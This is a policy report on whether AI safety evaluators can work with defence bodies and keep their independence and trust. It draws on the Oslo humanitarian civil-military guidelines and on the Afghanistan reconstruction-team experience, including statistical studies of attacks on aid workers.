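# Can AI safety researchers work with militaries without losing independence and trust?

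## Who is involved, and what independence and trust mean

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail, escape their operators' control or help people do harm, and try to make those things less likely. They work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and AI companies. Armed forces and intelligence services have begun to use the same systems that these researchers study, and agreements from May 2026 cover the use of commercial models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War). Defence officials who rely on a system want to know how it can fail, and many of the people best placed to tell them work outside the military.

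Suppose a defence ministry plans to use an AI model to summarise intelligence reports. It asks a small nonprofit that tests AI models to red-team this one, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The ministry offers money and a look at a kind of system the nonprofit has never seen, but it wants to read the results first and decide how much of them others may read. If the nonprofit refuses, the ministry may well deploy the model anyway, with less testing. If it accepts, people who trusted its reports may start to wonder whom it works for, which would make the reports less useful.

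In this report, a safety organisation is any body whose work is to find or reduce dangers from AI, and a defence body is any armed force, defence ministry, military research agency or intelligence service. Whether a safety organisation can help a defence body without losing its independence and other people's trust depends a good deal on which organisation it is and on what "independence" and "trust" mean.

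### What each side wants from the other

Defence bodies are short of people who understand modern AI. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), from Harvard and the US Army War College, write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that militaries worldwide have voiced concern about lacking the expertise to update their doctrine and rules as the technology changes. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Exercises in a forest would never reveal this fault, and the model is too opaque for an officer to find it by inspecting the model's inner workings. Researchers who routinely look for this sort of failure would know to test the model in the desert.

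According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Pentagon also lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, so officials buy AI systems on the basis of ad hoc assessments. A bipartisan Senate bill, which Vincent (2026) covered in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, and someone would need the expertise to judge what they report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, holds that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation, which is ordinary work for a developer's safety team, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against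 exploitation*.

Safety organisations mostly want influence and access, and sometimes money. The Pentagon already funds alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) through a programme called AICRAFT. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), writing from a US national laboratory, make the case for seeking influence in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that diplomats cannot limit military AI without new technical tools, and that AI researchers have to help build them. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical on the outside, because the two had different neutron signatures. Nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI model. To develop one that governments would accept, researchers would probably have to talk to the people who run the weapons.

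Such contact can give researchers access to people whom donors could not supply, as a 2023 workshop shows. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for research on how to keep autonomous ships and aircraft from starting a war by accident. It also advised another fund that gave the same amount. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an attendee's account of the workshop. Serving officers, Pentagon officials and people from leading AI companies criticized a draft paper and then played through an imagined 2030 crisis in the South China Sea. The attendee came away thinking that many of the relevant decision-makers had already been in the room.

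### Five kinds of safety organisation

A nonprofit evaluator's value depends almost entirely on its credibility. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though the companies do give it access and a significant amount of free model use. It already receives government money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office, which provides a small part of its income. Other evaluators have different funding rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair payment for such work, alongside a conflict-of-interest policy.

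Payment is where a defence contract could do its damage quietly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of outside auditors for AI companies, and they point out that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still feel that future work or continued access does. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A nonprofit with an income of $5 million that takes a $1 million defence contract is at 20% on the first day. (Brundage and colleagues allow that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, because there are so few companies to audit. There are not many defence ministries either.)

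University groups depend on publishing their work and collaborating with good researchers of any nationality. The dangers that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list for them include a laboratory gradually coming under military classification rules and a research programme being absorbed into a defence-funded one, away from open work. Some universities have already moved closer to defence. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024, counts among its partners Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Brian Sims, writing in *Security Matters*, put the initial government funding at £8.22 million. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* gives the mission as reducing "risks to and from AI". GCHQ does much of its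 work in secret, though the partnership does not mean that the academics' own papers have become secret.

A state institute already belongs to a government, so it isn't neutral to begin with, but working with a military could still reduce its access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If a company suspected that safety tests were being used in military planning, it might share less with the institute.

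Think tanks rely on their ability to bring people together. CNAS could convene military officers and AI researchers because both groups expected a fair hearing, and it would lose that ability if either group came to see it as speaking for the other.

Safety teams inside AI developers are also involved, and their employer may be selling to the same defence body that wants their help. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes large technology companies pitching safety ideas to the administration to keep getting federal contracts. The ideas may be good, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance on their own, and the same reasoning applies to a safety team. Its members could lose their standing with colleagues elsewhere in the field and their freedom to object inside the company.

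This difference affects how to interpret the evidence, because much of the public record about AI and the military concerns developers. When a developer quarrels with the Pentagon over terms, it is defending its product, revenue and reputation with customers, as well as any principles its leaders hold. The government can punish it by not buying. A nonprofit that sells nothing to the Pentagon doesn't face that threat, but it also lacks the developer's other customers and its lawyers. So whether a developer holds out for a condition or compromises does not show whether a ten-person evaluator could hold out for the same condition.

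### Independence, impartiality and neutrality

Independence is the ability to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without the partner's permission. Brundage and colleagues set a broader ideal, freedom from commercial or political influence, but influence is hard for outsiders to see. Anyone who can read the contract can check whether it gives the partner a veto over publication.

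An organisation can lose one part of its independence and keep the rest. This may have happened to the US state institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. By November it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that someone will alter or mute the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and more money, which it could use because its budget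 of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its staff may still be choosing good tests and reaching honest conclusions, but the public has little way of knowing without the reports.

Impartiality means applying the same standard to everyone. Neutrality is stricter and means not taking sides in a conflict. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the British institute would test AI models "wherever they come from". The institute is impartial if it gives a Chinese model and an American one the same test and marks them the same way. But it does take a side, and has never claimed otherwise. Kyle also announced that it would work with Dstl and the national security community and share its research with Britain's allies.

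CAISSI is a harder case. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists evaluating both American and adversary systems among its tasks. But the page calls for searching only adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and it also lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Each test might be fair, but the choice of what to test for is lopsided, and careful measurement won't correct that.

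A safety organisation that helps one country's armed forces but would refuse to help their rival probably cannot be strictly neutral. There may be exceptions, such as work on accident hotlines that both sides want. In most cases, though, the organisation can realistically hope to keep only its independence and impartiality, and it would be wise not to claim more.

### Credibility and trust

A finding is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe it, meaning that they can inspect the method, the record is sound, and nobody with a stake in the result could have changed it. Outsiders trust a finding when they do believe it and act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the same warning applies to claims about whether an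 AI system is safe.

The nonprofit in the earlier example might keep full control of its conclusions, test the model on a classified network and find it adequate. Because the test data are secret, it would publish only one paragraph. If nobody had pressured it, it would still be independent, but a sceptical reader could not distinguish that paragraph from one the ministry had dictated, and might reasonably decline to believe it.

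People can also distrust researchers before there is any work to judge. When the British institute announced its partnership with Dstl, Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that it would examine the risks of military AI. She also warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. She objected to the arrangement itself, so good test results alone would not address her concern. Nonprofit evaluators face similar doubts. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that the field's independence was in question just as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with it. METR refuses company money, which removes one reason for suspicion, but it still depends on companies for access.

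AI safety nonprofits around the world use the British institute's testing tools even though the institute is part of a government, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. An evaluator can run a tool to check whether it works, without having to trust anyone's claims about it.

### Whose trust is at stake

Trust always belongs to somebody, and a safety organisation that works with a defence body has four audiences to think about.

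The defence partner has to believe that the organisation will keep real secrets and will report faults accurately, without exaggerating them to make a political point. If the partner doubts either, it will stop showing the organisation anything of interest.

The organisation's staff, and others in their field, want to know what their work is for. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military programmes may recruit civilian researchers without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. Someone who joined to study loss of control, and later learns that the results were used in a targeting system, has a fair complaint even if the contract was lawful and the money was well spent.

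The public mostly cannot check technical claims, so it judges them by who makes them and who pays. It is also the audience least likely to hear the details of a classified project.

Trust among foreign colleagues matters because AI safety research is international. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of state bodies with ten members, including Kenya, Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network aims to build internationally recognised ways of evaluating advanced AI. The American delegates have a mandate to secure US dominance of international standards, which their colleagues can read on a public website. China is not a member, so Chinese researchers have even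 less reason to assume that the American or British institute is acting in good faith.

Most of the difficulty comes from these audiences wanting different things. Secrecy reassures a defence partner but makes the public and foreign colleagues uneasy. A public promise never to work on weapons may please the staff and end the partnership.

### Why the comparison with humanitarian work

Relief agencies have faced a version of this problem for decades. After an earthquake or in a war, the only helicopters may belong to an army. The agencies need them, but they also need every side to believe that they don't work for that army, because otherwise armed groups may block their convoys or attack their staff. This problem led to written rules, the best known of which are the Oslo Guidelines on the use of military assets in disaster relief. There is also a long record of what happened when agencies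 did or didn't follow such rules, and AI safety has no record of that length.

Relief agencies have experience working as outsiders alongside one party to a conflict while the other party watches. Financial auditing, the model that Brundage and colleagues draw on, is more useful for understanding fees and conflicts of interest, but an auditor's client is not usually at war. Nuclear arms control, which Fujimoto and Benz prefer, is more useful for understanding verification, but arms inspectors work for governments that have already agreed to let them in.

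The analogy is imperfect because a relief agency borrows the army's equipment for its own civilian purpose, whereas a safety organisation lends its skill to the army's purpose, which seems more compromising. But the relief agency usually risks more, since fighters may shoot an aid worker they take for a soldier, while people will mostly just ignore an evaluator they take for a military contractor.

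## What the Oslo Guidelines say and how far they apply

The Oslo Guidelines set the conditions under which relief agencies may use a foreign military's resources after a disaster. The current text is the *Guidelines on the Use of Foreign Military and Civil Defence Assets* (2007), published by the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). "Military and civil defence assets" (MCDA) are the personnel, equipment, supplies and services that armed forces or civil defence bodies provide for relief work, such as a helicopter with its crew.

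### Origins and standing

Work on the guidelines began in 1992. Fourteen states took part, including the United States, Russia, Indonesia and Kenya, along with NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. More than 180 delegates attended a conference in Oslo in January 1994, and the guidelines came out that May. States likely to lend military help worked on the draft with states likely to receive it, which may be why commanders keep so much freedom under the guidelines.

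In 2005 armies sent more help to natural disasters than ever before. After the October earthquake in Pakistan, military helicopters flew what was then the largest humanitarian airlift of its kind, according to *Military responses to natural disasters*, a Humanitarian Practice Network article by Charles-Antoine Hofmann and Laura Hudson of the British Red Cross. Norway, Switzerland and Sweden then led an update of the Oslo Guidelines, published in November 2006. A smaller revision a year later clarified the paragraph on last resort and added the word "foreign" to the title. The guidelines do not discourage a country from using its own army, which is often the first to reach a disaster.

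The guidelines are not binding on states (paragraph 16), which are only encouraged to follow them. The UN's humanitarian agencies have agreed to them, as has the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, through which UN agencies coordinate with the Red Cross and large charities. UNHCR's *The Use of Military and Civil Defence Assets (MCDA)* (2025), written for the UN refugee agency's staff, still relies on the 2007 version.

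### The rules one by one

Paragraph 20 starts from three principles: humanity, neutrality and impartiality. It omits independence, which the UN General Assembly added in later resolutions. *Disaster Response in Asia and the Pacific* (2021) defines independence as autonomy from the political, economic, military or other objectives that anyone may have in the area. This is more demanding than the freedom to choose questions and publish answers, because an evaluator could have that freedom by contract and still spend its time on a ministry's objectives.

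The best-known rule is that foreign military assets are a last resort. Under paragraph 5, an agency should ask for one only where there is "no comparable civilian alternative" and only that asset can meet a critical need. Under paragraph 32(ii), a civilian alternative counts only if it is available in the time required. For example, a charter aircraft that could arrive in ten days is not an alternative for people who will run out of water in two. The test is looser for foreign civil protection teams that are civilian in nature, which agencies may use simply because they are fast or specialised.

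Hofmann and Hudson found the test easy to apply at the start of a disaster but harder to apply later. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, after the 2004 tsunami, people would have died if aid had waited for civilian planes, so the military helicopters met the test. Deciding when to return to civilian transport was more difficult, partly because borrowed helicopters look free to the agency using them.

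The request comes from one official, either the Humanitarian Coordinator, who leads the UN's relief effort in the country, or the UN's resident head there if nobody holds that post (paragraphs 32(i) and 68). The coordinator needs the affected state's consent and must decide on humanitarian criteria alone. OCHA then passes the request to governments that might help. The sample form in the annex asks for the transport of four snow-clearing vehicles, gives the weight of each and the width of the blades, and states the purpose as reaching mountain villages cut off by snow. Agencies may bypass the coordinator when people are about to die, but they must report it and say when they expect to release the asset (paragraph 78).

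Sending every request through one person also protects the other agencies. UNHCR tells its staff to consult everyone working in the area before using military help, because the damage to reputation affects them all.

The rule on civilian control is weaker than it sounds. The humanitarian organisation has authority over the operation as a whole, but the soldiers still take orders from their own officers (paragraph 32(iii)). The agency tells a unit what it wants done and leaves the commander as much freedom as possible in how to do it (paragraph 79). Commanders will normally decline missions they consider too risky or inappropriate (paragraph 37). In practice, civilian control means that the agency chooses the task and can stop requesting military help.

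Paragraph 1 of the Oslo Guidelines sorts help by its distance from the people receiving it. Direct assistance means handing out goods face to face. Indirect assistance is at least one step removed, such as flying in food or relief workers. Infrastructure support means general services, such as road repair and power generation, that benefit the relief effort and everyone else. Soldiers should stay out of direct assistance as far as possible so that people can tell them from aid workers (paragraph 32(iv)). UNHCR grades the same categories by reputational risk. It rates the risk as high for direct assistance and slight for infrastructure support because hardly anyone associates a repaired road with an aid agency.

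Some rules deal with motives and appearances. Foreign troops on relief missions should in principle come unarmed (paragraph 29). Nobody may treat a request for help as an endorsement of a military operation (paragraph 42). States lending assets to the UN may not use the mission for intelligence collection, propaganda or psychological operations (paragraph 98).

Under the guidelines, the affected state should get the help free unless the governments concerned agree otherwise, and the state lending the assets should not pay for it from its development budget (paragraphs 27 and 28). Hofmann and Hudson note that military assets usually cost more than civilian ones. They worry that heavy use of military assets could eventually shrink the budgets for ordinary aid, even in countries such as Britain that account for the two separately.

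Any loan should have limits in time and scale from the outset, with a plan for how civilians will take over the job (paragraph 32(v)). The lender may recall its helicopters for a more important military mission, so agencies must avoid becoming dependent on them (paragraph 34). The affected state can also set limits, as Indonesia did after the tsunami when it accepted a good deal of foreign military help but capped deployments at 90 days.

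The guidelines end with a model agreement that governments can adapt instead of negotiating one from scratch during a disaster. It covers practical matters such as radio frequencies and customs duties. Members of the visiting force have permanent immunity from the host's courts for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and their own government agrees to exercise jurisdiction over any crimes they commit. Private claims that the host's courts cannot hear go to a commission with one member from each government and a jointly appointed chair. If the governments cannot agree on a chair within 30 days, either may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The agreement ends when the last members of the force leave, but its clauses on disputes continue to apply until pending claims are settled.

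### The stricter rules for wars

The Oslo Guidelines apply only "in times of peace" (paragraph 10). A companion text, the MCDA Guidelines of 2003, covers wars. OCHA's *Civil-Military Guidelines & Reference for Complex Emergencies* reprints the 2006 revision of that text. A complex emergency is a humanitarian crisis in which conflict has caused a total or considerable breakdown of authority, and which is too large for any one agency.

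Much of the wording matches the Oslo text. The most important rule is in paragraph 25, which bars humanitarian agencies from using the assets of belligerents or of units actively engaged in combat. The Oslo Guidelines contain a similar bar in paragraph 23, which also covers forces that people may only perceive as belligerents. Such a bar excludes few militaries that could lend assets in a peacetime flood, but in a war it can exclude most of the helicopters in the country.

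A reference paper in the same booklet, which the Inter-Agency Standing Committee endorsed in 2004, allows exceptions to the bar. Agencies may use a fighting army's assets inside the war zone in extreme circumstances, for instance when there is no other way to reach a highly vulnerable population. Outside the war zone, they may use those assets under the ordinary rules, but should first look for a lender that isn't fighting.

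The MCDA Guidelines are stricter because a mistake does more harm. When an agency loses its neutrality, fighters may attack its staff and the people it is helping, and may shut it out of later crises (paragraph 32). The guidelines therefore give decision-makers ten questions to answer first. One is whether the lender is a party to the conflict, and another is how the decision will affect the people in need and other humanitarian organisations in the medium to long term. Armies that offer help may have purely humanitarian motives, but they may also want to legitimise a mission, gather intelligence or make their own troops safer (paragraph 35).

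According to OCHA's *Guidance Note on Developing Country Specific Humanitarian Civil-Military Coordination Guidelines*, it is no longer easy to tell which set of rules applies, because the old distinction between a "pure" natural disaster and a complex emergency has given way to mixed situations that need their own rules. Aceh was already a mixed situation in 2004, when the tsunami struck a province where the government was fighting separatists.

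### The dispute over last resort

Many people in Asia doubt that foreign armies should be a last resort. Governments and aid bodies there spent five years of conferences drafting OCHA's *Asia-Pacific Regional Guidelines For The Use Of Foreign Military Assets* (2014). The text is voluntary, like the Oslo Guidelines, and its drafters meant the two to be read together. But as Simm points out in *Disaster Militarism?* (2019), it acknowledges that military assets are often the first to respond to disasters in the region. Simm argues that the Oslo Guidelines describe what European states do within Europe more than they set a global standard, and that the Asia-Pacific text is closer to practice elsewhere. In Simm's view, whether military aid is lawful and politically acceptable depends mainly on the type of aid.

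The Oslo test governs what UN agencies ask for, which resolves part of the conflict. According to the guidelines, most foreign military help in natural disasters arrives under agreements between governments (paragraph 31). Those governments need not apply the test, so an army invited by a neighbouring country can be the first to arrive even though UN agencies treat it as a last resort.

That reading keeps the rule consistent but makes it less important, because a test that most deployments never face can do little to restrain them. It also leaves open a question that the 2004 reference paper listed as unresolved, "Who defines last resort". The affected state, the coordinator and the lending army may each answer it differently.

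Asian governments have focused more on planning. DKI APCSS (2020), from a Pentagon-funded centre for security studies in Hawaii, describes standard procedures, many joint exercises and integrated plans for the region's most likely and most dangerous disasters. If soldiers are coming anyway, it makes sense to agree on their tasks beforehand. Similarly, if a defence body is going to use an AI model whatever outsiders think, a safety organisation might conclude that a rule about when to help is less useful than a clear list of the help it may give.

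### Testing the comparison

Because a safety organisation lends where a relief agency borrows, its counterpart in the Oslo Guidelines is in some respects the army.

The Oslo Guidelines let armies register in advance what they might lend to a relief operation and on what conditions, without any obligation to supply it (paragraph 100). Armies can also decline a mission, keep command of their own people and call them home. A safety organisation could reasonably want the same terms. It might publish a list of the kinds of testing it would do for a defence body, with its conditions, before anyone offers it money. But it lacks an army's bargaining power. A relief agency with stranded villagers to reach cannot easily argue with the only people who have helicopters, whereas a defence ministry can often find another contractor.

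The reputational risk, by contrast, falls on the civilians whether they give help or receive it. The 2004 reference paper warns that an agency can attract suspicion whether it mentions its contacts with an army or conceals them. An AI evaluator with a classified contract faces the same choice.

The nearest humanitarian rule on civilians helping soldiers is in paragraph 23 of that paper, which states that humanitarian organisations "must not implement tasks on behalf of the military". Applied literally to AI safety, this would rule out most defence contracts, because an evaluator that tests a ministry's model at the ministry's request is performing a task on its behalf. But aid workers follow the rule because they need every armed group's permission to cross its territory, and an evaluator in an office needs no such permission. The rule probably applies most strongly to organisations that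 depend on colleagues in rival countries, and least to a state institute that has never claimed to be neutral.

The same paper does let aid agencies give armies information that can prevent accidental attacks, including the locations of aid staff and buildings, convoy routes and major civilian movements. Agencies should withhold anything that might endanger lives or compromise their neutrality. The paper also raises the question of how to ensure that an army does not misuse information about where civilians are going. AI researchers would face a harder version of this problem. If they tell a ministry that its targeting model misidentifies vehicles in the desert, they may prevent strikes on the wrong vehicles, but they also make strikes on the intended ones more reliable.

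A larger difference is that a safety organisation cannot take its expertise back. The Oslo rules on time limits assume that the helicopter will fly home and the army's part in the relief work will end. When a safety organisation ends a contract, the defence body keeps the test methods, the reports and whatever its staff have learned. Some of this will go out of date as new models replace the ones tested, so refusing to update it has some effect. Most of it will stay useful for purposes that the researchers never agreed to. The initial decision to work with a military therefore matters more for a safety organisation than for a relief agency, which can correct a mistake by sending the soldiers away.

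The peacetime limit is also a problem, because defence bodies buy AI systems in peacetime and keep them when a war begins. An organisation that started under rules like the Oslo Guidelines could therefore find itself under rules like the MCDA Guidelines without signing anything new. The bar on belligerents would then require it to stop, although stopping may achieve little by that point. The bar also applies to "forces" or "units", and a defence ministry contains many of both. Work for a military research agency may be far from combat, or it may supply the units doing the fighting.

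Finally, AI safety has no equivalent of the Humanitarian Coordinator. No one can decide for the field whether a defence body's request is justified, or tell a small evaluator that its contract will make work harder for everyone else. No one maintains common rules for the field either, as OCHA does for relief work. Maintaining them takes considerable work even with a UN office in charge. *Re-assessing OCHA's Civil-Military Coordination Service* (2024), from CHRHS, a research centre at Brown University, identified 12 gaps in that office's work and recommended rebuilding its partnerships and its ways of getting feedback.

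The table translates the main rules. Paragraph numbers refer to the Oslo Guidelines unless marked MCDA.

| Rule | Purpose | Nearest equivalent for a safety organisation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last resort (5, 32(ii)) | Keep military involvement in relief rare | Help only where the danger is serious and no other competent body could deal with it in time | Partly: a defence body may have other testers, but outsiders cannot easily judge how good they are |
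| Request by a coordinator on humanitarian criteria alone (32(i), 68) | Keep politics, and one agency's haste, out of the decision | People with no stake in the income decide on safety grounds, after consulting others in the field | Partly: nobody can decide for the whole field |
| Civilian control of the operation (32(iii), 37) | Keep relief work civilian in character | Control over its own tests and conclusions | Partly: the defence body controls how it uses the system |
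| Preference for indirect help and infrastructure support (1, 32(iv)) | Let people tell soldiers from aid workers | Preference for work further from the use of force | Partly: the same finding may serve an office tool and a weapon |
| No charge to the affected state (27) | Spare a country in crisis the bill | Work without a fee, or with money from elsewhere | Partly: this removes pressure from fees, but donors end up subsidising a defence ministry |
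| Limits in time and an exit plan (32(v), 72) | Stop a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent | A fixed term, and a plan for who does the testing afterwards | Partly: the people can leave but the knowledge stays |
| No dependence on military resources (34) | Let relief continue if the lender recalls its assets | Keep defence income and access small enough to lose | Fully |
| Bar on belligerents and units in combat (23; MCDA 25) | Avoid taking sides, or seeming to | Refuse work for forces at war | Partly: a system tested in peacetime may go to war later |
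| No endorsement (42) | Stop anyone using a request for help to justify an operation | A written statement that testing a system does not mean approving its use | Fully |
| No intelligence collection or propaganda (98) | Keep the lender from exploiting relief work | A promise not to use the organisation's contacts for intelligence, or its name for publicity | Fully |
| Consent of the affected state (25, 51) | Respect sovereignty | None, since nobody will ask the other side in a war | Not at all |
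| Model agreement (Annex I) | Settle legal questions before a crisis | A standard contract with outside arbitration and clauses that outlast the work | Partly: a private body cannot expect diplomatic immunities |

The Oslo Guidelines have no rule on publishing findings, probably because the relief work they cover, such as flying helicopters, does not produce any. Two companion texts do deal with sharing information. The MCDA Guidelines say that armies should try not to classify what they learn about the state of the population and its essential services, and should share it with UN agencies (MCDA 52). The 2004 reference paper protects the free flow of communication between aid agencies and the media. Neither text would entitle an evaluator to publish what it had learned inside a secret programme, so the evaluator would have to negotiate that right.

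## What happened when aid and military roles were mixed

A government can damage the standing of civilian helpers in at least three ways. It can use a civilian role as cover for secret work, as the CIA did with a vaccination campaign in Pakistan. Its soldiers can look and act so much like aid workers that people can no longer tell them apart, as aid agencies complained in Afghanistan. Or it can control the protection, permission or money the helpers need, as Israel and the United States did in Gaza. The evidence of harm is strong for Pakistan, but for Afghanistan it is weaker than many aid workers assume.

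### Afghanistan after 2001

On 26 October 2001, less than three weeks after the bombing of Afghanistan began, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the leaders of American charities that they were "a force multiplier for us" and "an important part of our combat team". Aid workers were still quoting the first phrase against the United States years later. Washington File's *Powell Attacks Terrorists as Threat to Civilization* (2001) gives the full speech, in which Powell also said that cooperating with charities is not the same as co-opting them, and that their independence is what makes them so valuable. He had run a charity himself and evidently meant the military language as praise, but an Afghan deciding whether to trust a foreign doctor was unlikely to hear what he had said about independence.

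A year later the US government began setting up Provincial Reconstruction Teams, units of 100 to 250 troops with some civilian officials attached. *Blurred Lines?* (Mitchell, 2015) describes their growth from one team in the city of Gardez to 26, led by 14 nations. The teams refurbished schools, trained police and medical staff, and supported elections. They stayed out of combat operations, but their official mission was to extend the Afghan government's authority as part of the coalition's strategy against the insurgency. The last teams were due to close by the end of 2014.

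The teams' defenders argued that armed protection let civilian officials work in places that aid agencies had left. After the Taliban killed two German civilians in Paktia province in 2003, most aid agencies left the province for more than a year, while the soldiers carried on with reconstruction. Hamid Karzai, then Afghanistan's interim president, was enthusiastic about the idea, and according to ODI, a British think tank, many governments that contributed troops saw the teams as innovative.

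Aid agencies objected to how the soldiers behaved. One commander let his troops grow beards, wear baseball caps and mix with people in the market, hoping they would seem less frightening. Kenny Gluck of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, described armed soldiers in civilian clothes who drove around in white cars providing health care. Some walked into clinics MSF was already running. The military gave up the civilian clothes after complaints, and a later handbook told armed team members not to visit an aid agency's office without permission. Aid agencies also added to the confusion between soldiers and aid workers, since they often drove the same vehicles as the military and set up their bases nearby.

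In the spring of 2004, coalition forces in southern Afghanistan handed out leaflets with a picture of a girl carrying a bag of wheat. The text told readers to pass on information about the Taliban and al-Qaeda "in order to have a continuation of the provision of humanitarian aid". MSF's *Coalition forces endanger humanitarian action in Afghanistan* (2004) published the wording on 12 May and warned that it would lead to attacks on aid workers. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the US military admitted distributing the leaflets and apologised. A State Department spokesman insisted that the United States had never made aid conditional on cooperation. The admission and the denial can both be true if the threat was a bluff, but people reading the leaflet could not have known whether it was.

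Three weeks later, on 2 June, gunmen ambushed a clearly marked MSF car in Badghis province, in the northwest, and killed five staff. MSF's *Doctors Without Borders Shocked by Killing of 5 Staff in Afghanistan* (2004) identifies them as Hélène de Beir, the project coordinator; Willem Kwint, a logistician; Egil Tynaes, a doctor; Fasil Ahmad, a translator; and Besmillah, the driver. A man presenting himself as a Taliban spokesman claimed responsibility, saying "they worked for the Americans against us using the cover of aid work". On 28 July, MSF announced that it was closing all its programmes in Afghanistan, where it had worked for 24 years. It had about 80 foreign staff and 1,400 Afghan staff in 13 provinces.

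MSF's *Transcript of Press Conference held in Kabul, Afghanistan on July 28, 2004* (2004) gives a more complicated account than the one people often retell, in which the army blurred the roles and the Taliban then killed the doctors. Afghan investigators had told MSF that they did not believe the Taliban were involved, and according to RFE/RL, senior officials blamed a local police chief who was angry at losing his job. When a journalist asked Gluck about his reasons for leaving, he first listed the government's failure to prosecute anyone and the Taliban's threat of further attacks. The blurring of roles had gone on for years without making MSF plan to leave.

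So the killers may not have cared whom MSF worked for. But the coalition's conduct had made a false accusation easier to believe, and MSF could do little to refute it. MSF had complained about that conduct for three years in meetings with American and British officials. A US military spokesman, Jon Siepmann, replied that poor security was not "an effective excuse" for leaving. Oxfam, which had about 300 staff in the country, decided to stay.

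### Whether the teams put aid workers in danger

Eleven aid agencies said in 2009 that military involvement in aid had endangered their staff. Researchers have tried to test this claim with data, with mixed results.

The earliest statistical attempt was *Indicators of NGO Security in Afghanistan* (Watts, 2004), a course paper from the US Military Academy. Watts counted armed attacks on aid workers in Afghanistan's 32 provinces from January 2003 to mid-February 2004. Provinces with US forces had 1.42 attacks per 100,000 inhabitants, against 0.50 in provinces without them. The difference may reflect armies sending troops to places that are already dangerous. Once Watts added other variables, such as a border with Pakistan, the presence of US forces no longer helped to predict attacks. His final model covered only 26 provinces because of missing data, and he could not test the effect of reconstruction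 teams because hardly any existed yet.

Watts also interviewed people who knew the country, and they disagreed. One US Army officer thought the troops' presence increased attacks on aid workers, because local people could not tell them apart. Another thought the army simply operated in the most dangerous places. Paul Barker, who ran CARE International's work in Afghanistan, found it hard to link US forces to attacks in general, but reported that aid agencies in the south and east felt safer with no visible connection to the military.

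Mitchell returned to the question with data on all 34 provinces (there were two more by then) for 2010 and 2011, when the teams were well established. The data on security incidents came from the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office, which collected reports from aid agencies. Provinces averaged about four and a half incidents a year. Mitchell's regression allowed for other differences between provinces, including opium cultivation, coalition deaths, attacks on journalists and how much aid agencies spent. A province with a reconstruction team had about 3.3 more incidents a year than an otherwise similar province without one.

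Mitchell also ran a model that separated the 12 American-led teams from those led by other countries. The other countries' teams were associated with about 2.8 extra incidents a year. The estimate for American teams was about 1.7, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Mitchell concluded that a general "blurred lines" explanation did not hold, because it implies that any country's soldiers should have caused the confusion.

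That conclusion is probably too strong. The standard error on the American estimate is about 1.9, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two fewer incidents a year to five more. That range includes both zero and the full effect that Mitchell found for the other teams, so the data do not show that American teams were any safer for aid workers. The model also has 17 explanatory variables for only 68 observations, and the incident count includes crimes against aid workers that may have had nothing to do with soldiers. Nobody knew how many aid workers were in each province. Badghis, where the five MSF staff died, had no incidents in either year, which could mean that it had become safe or that few aid workers were left to attack.

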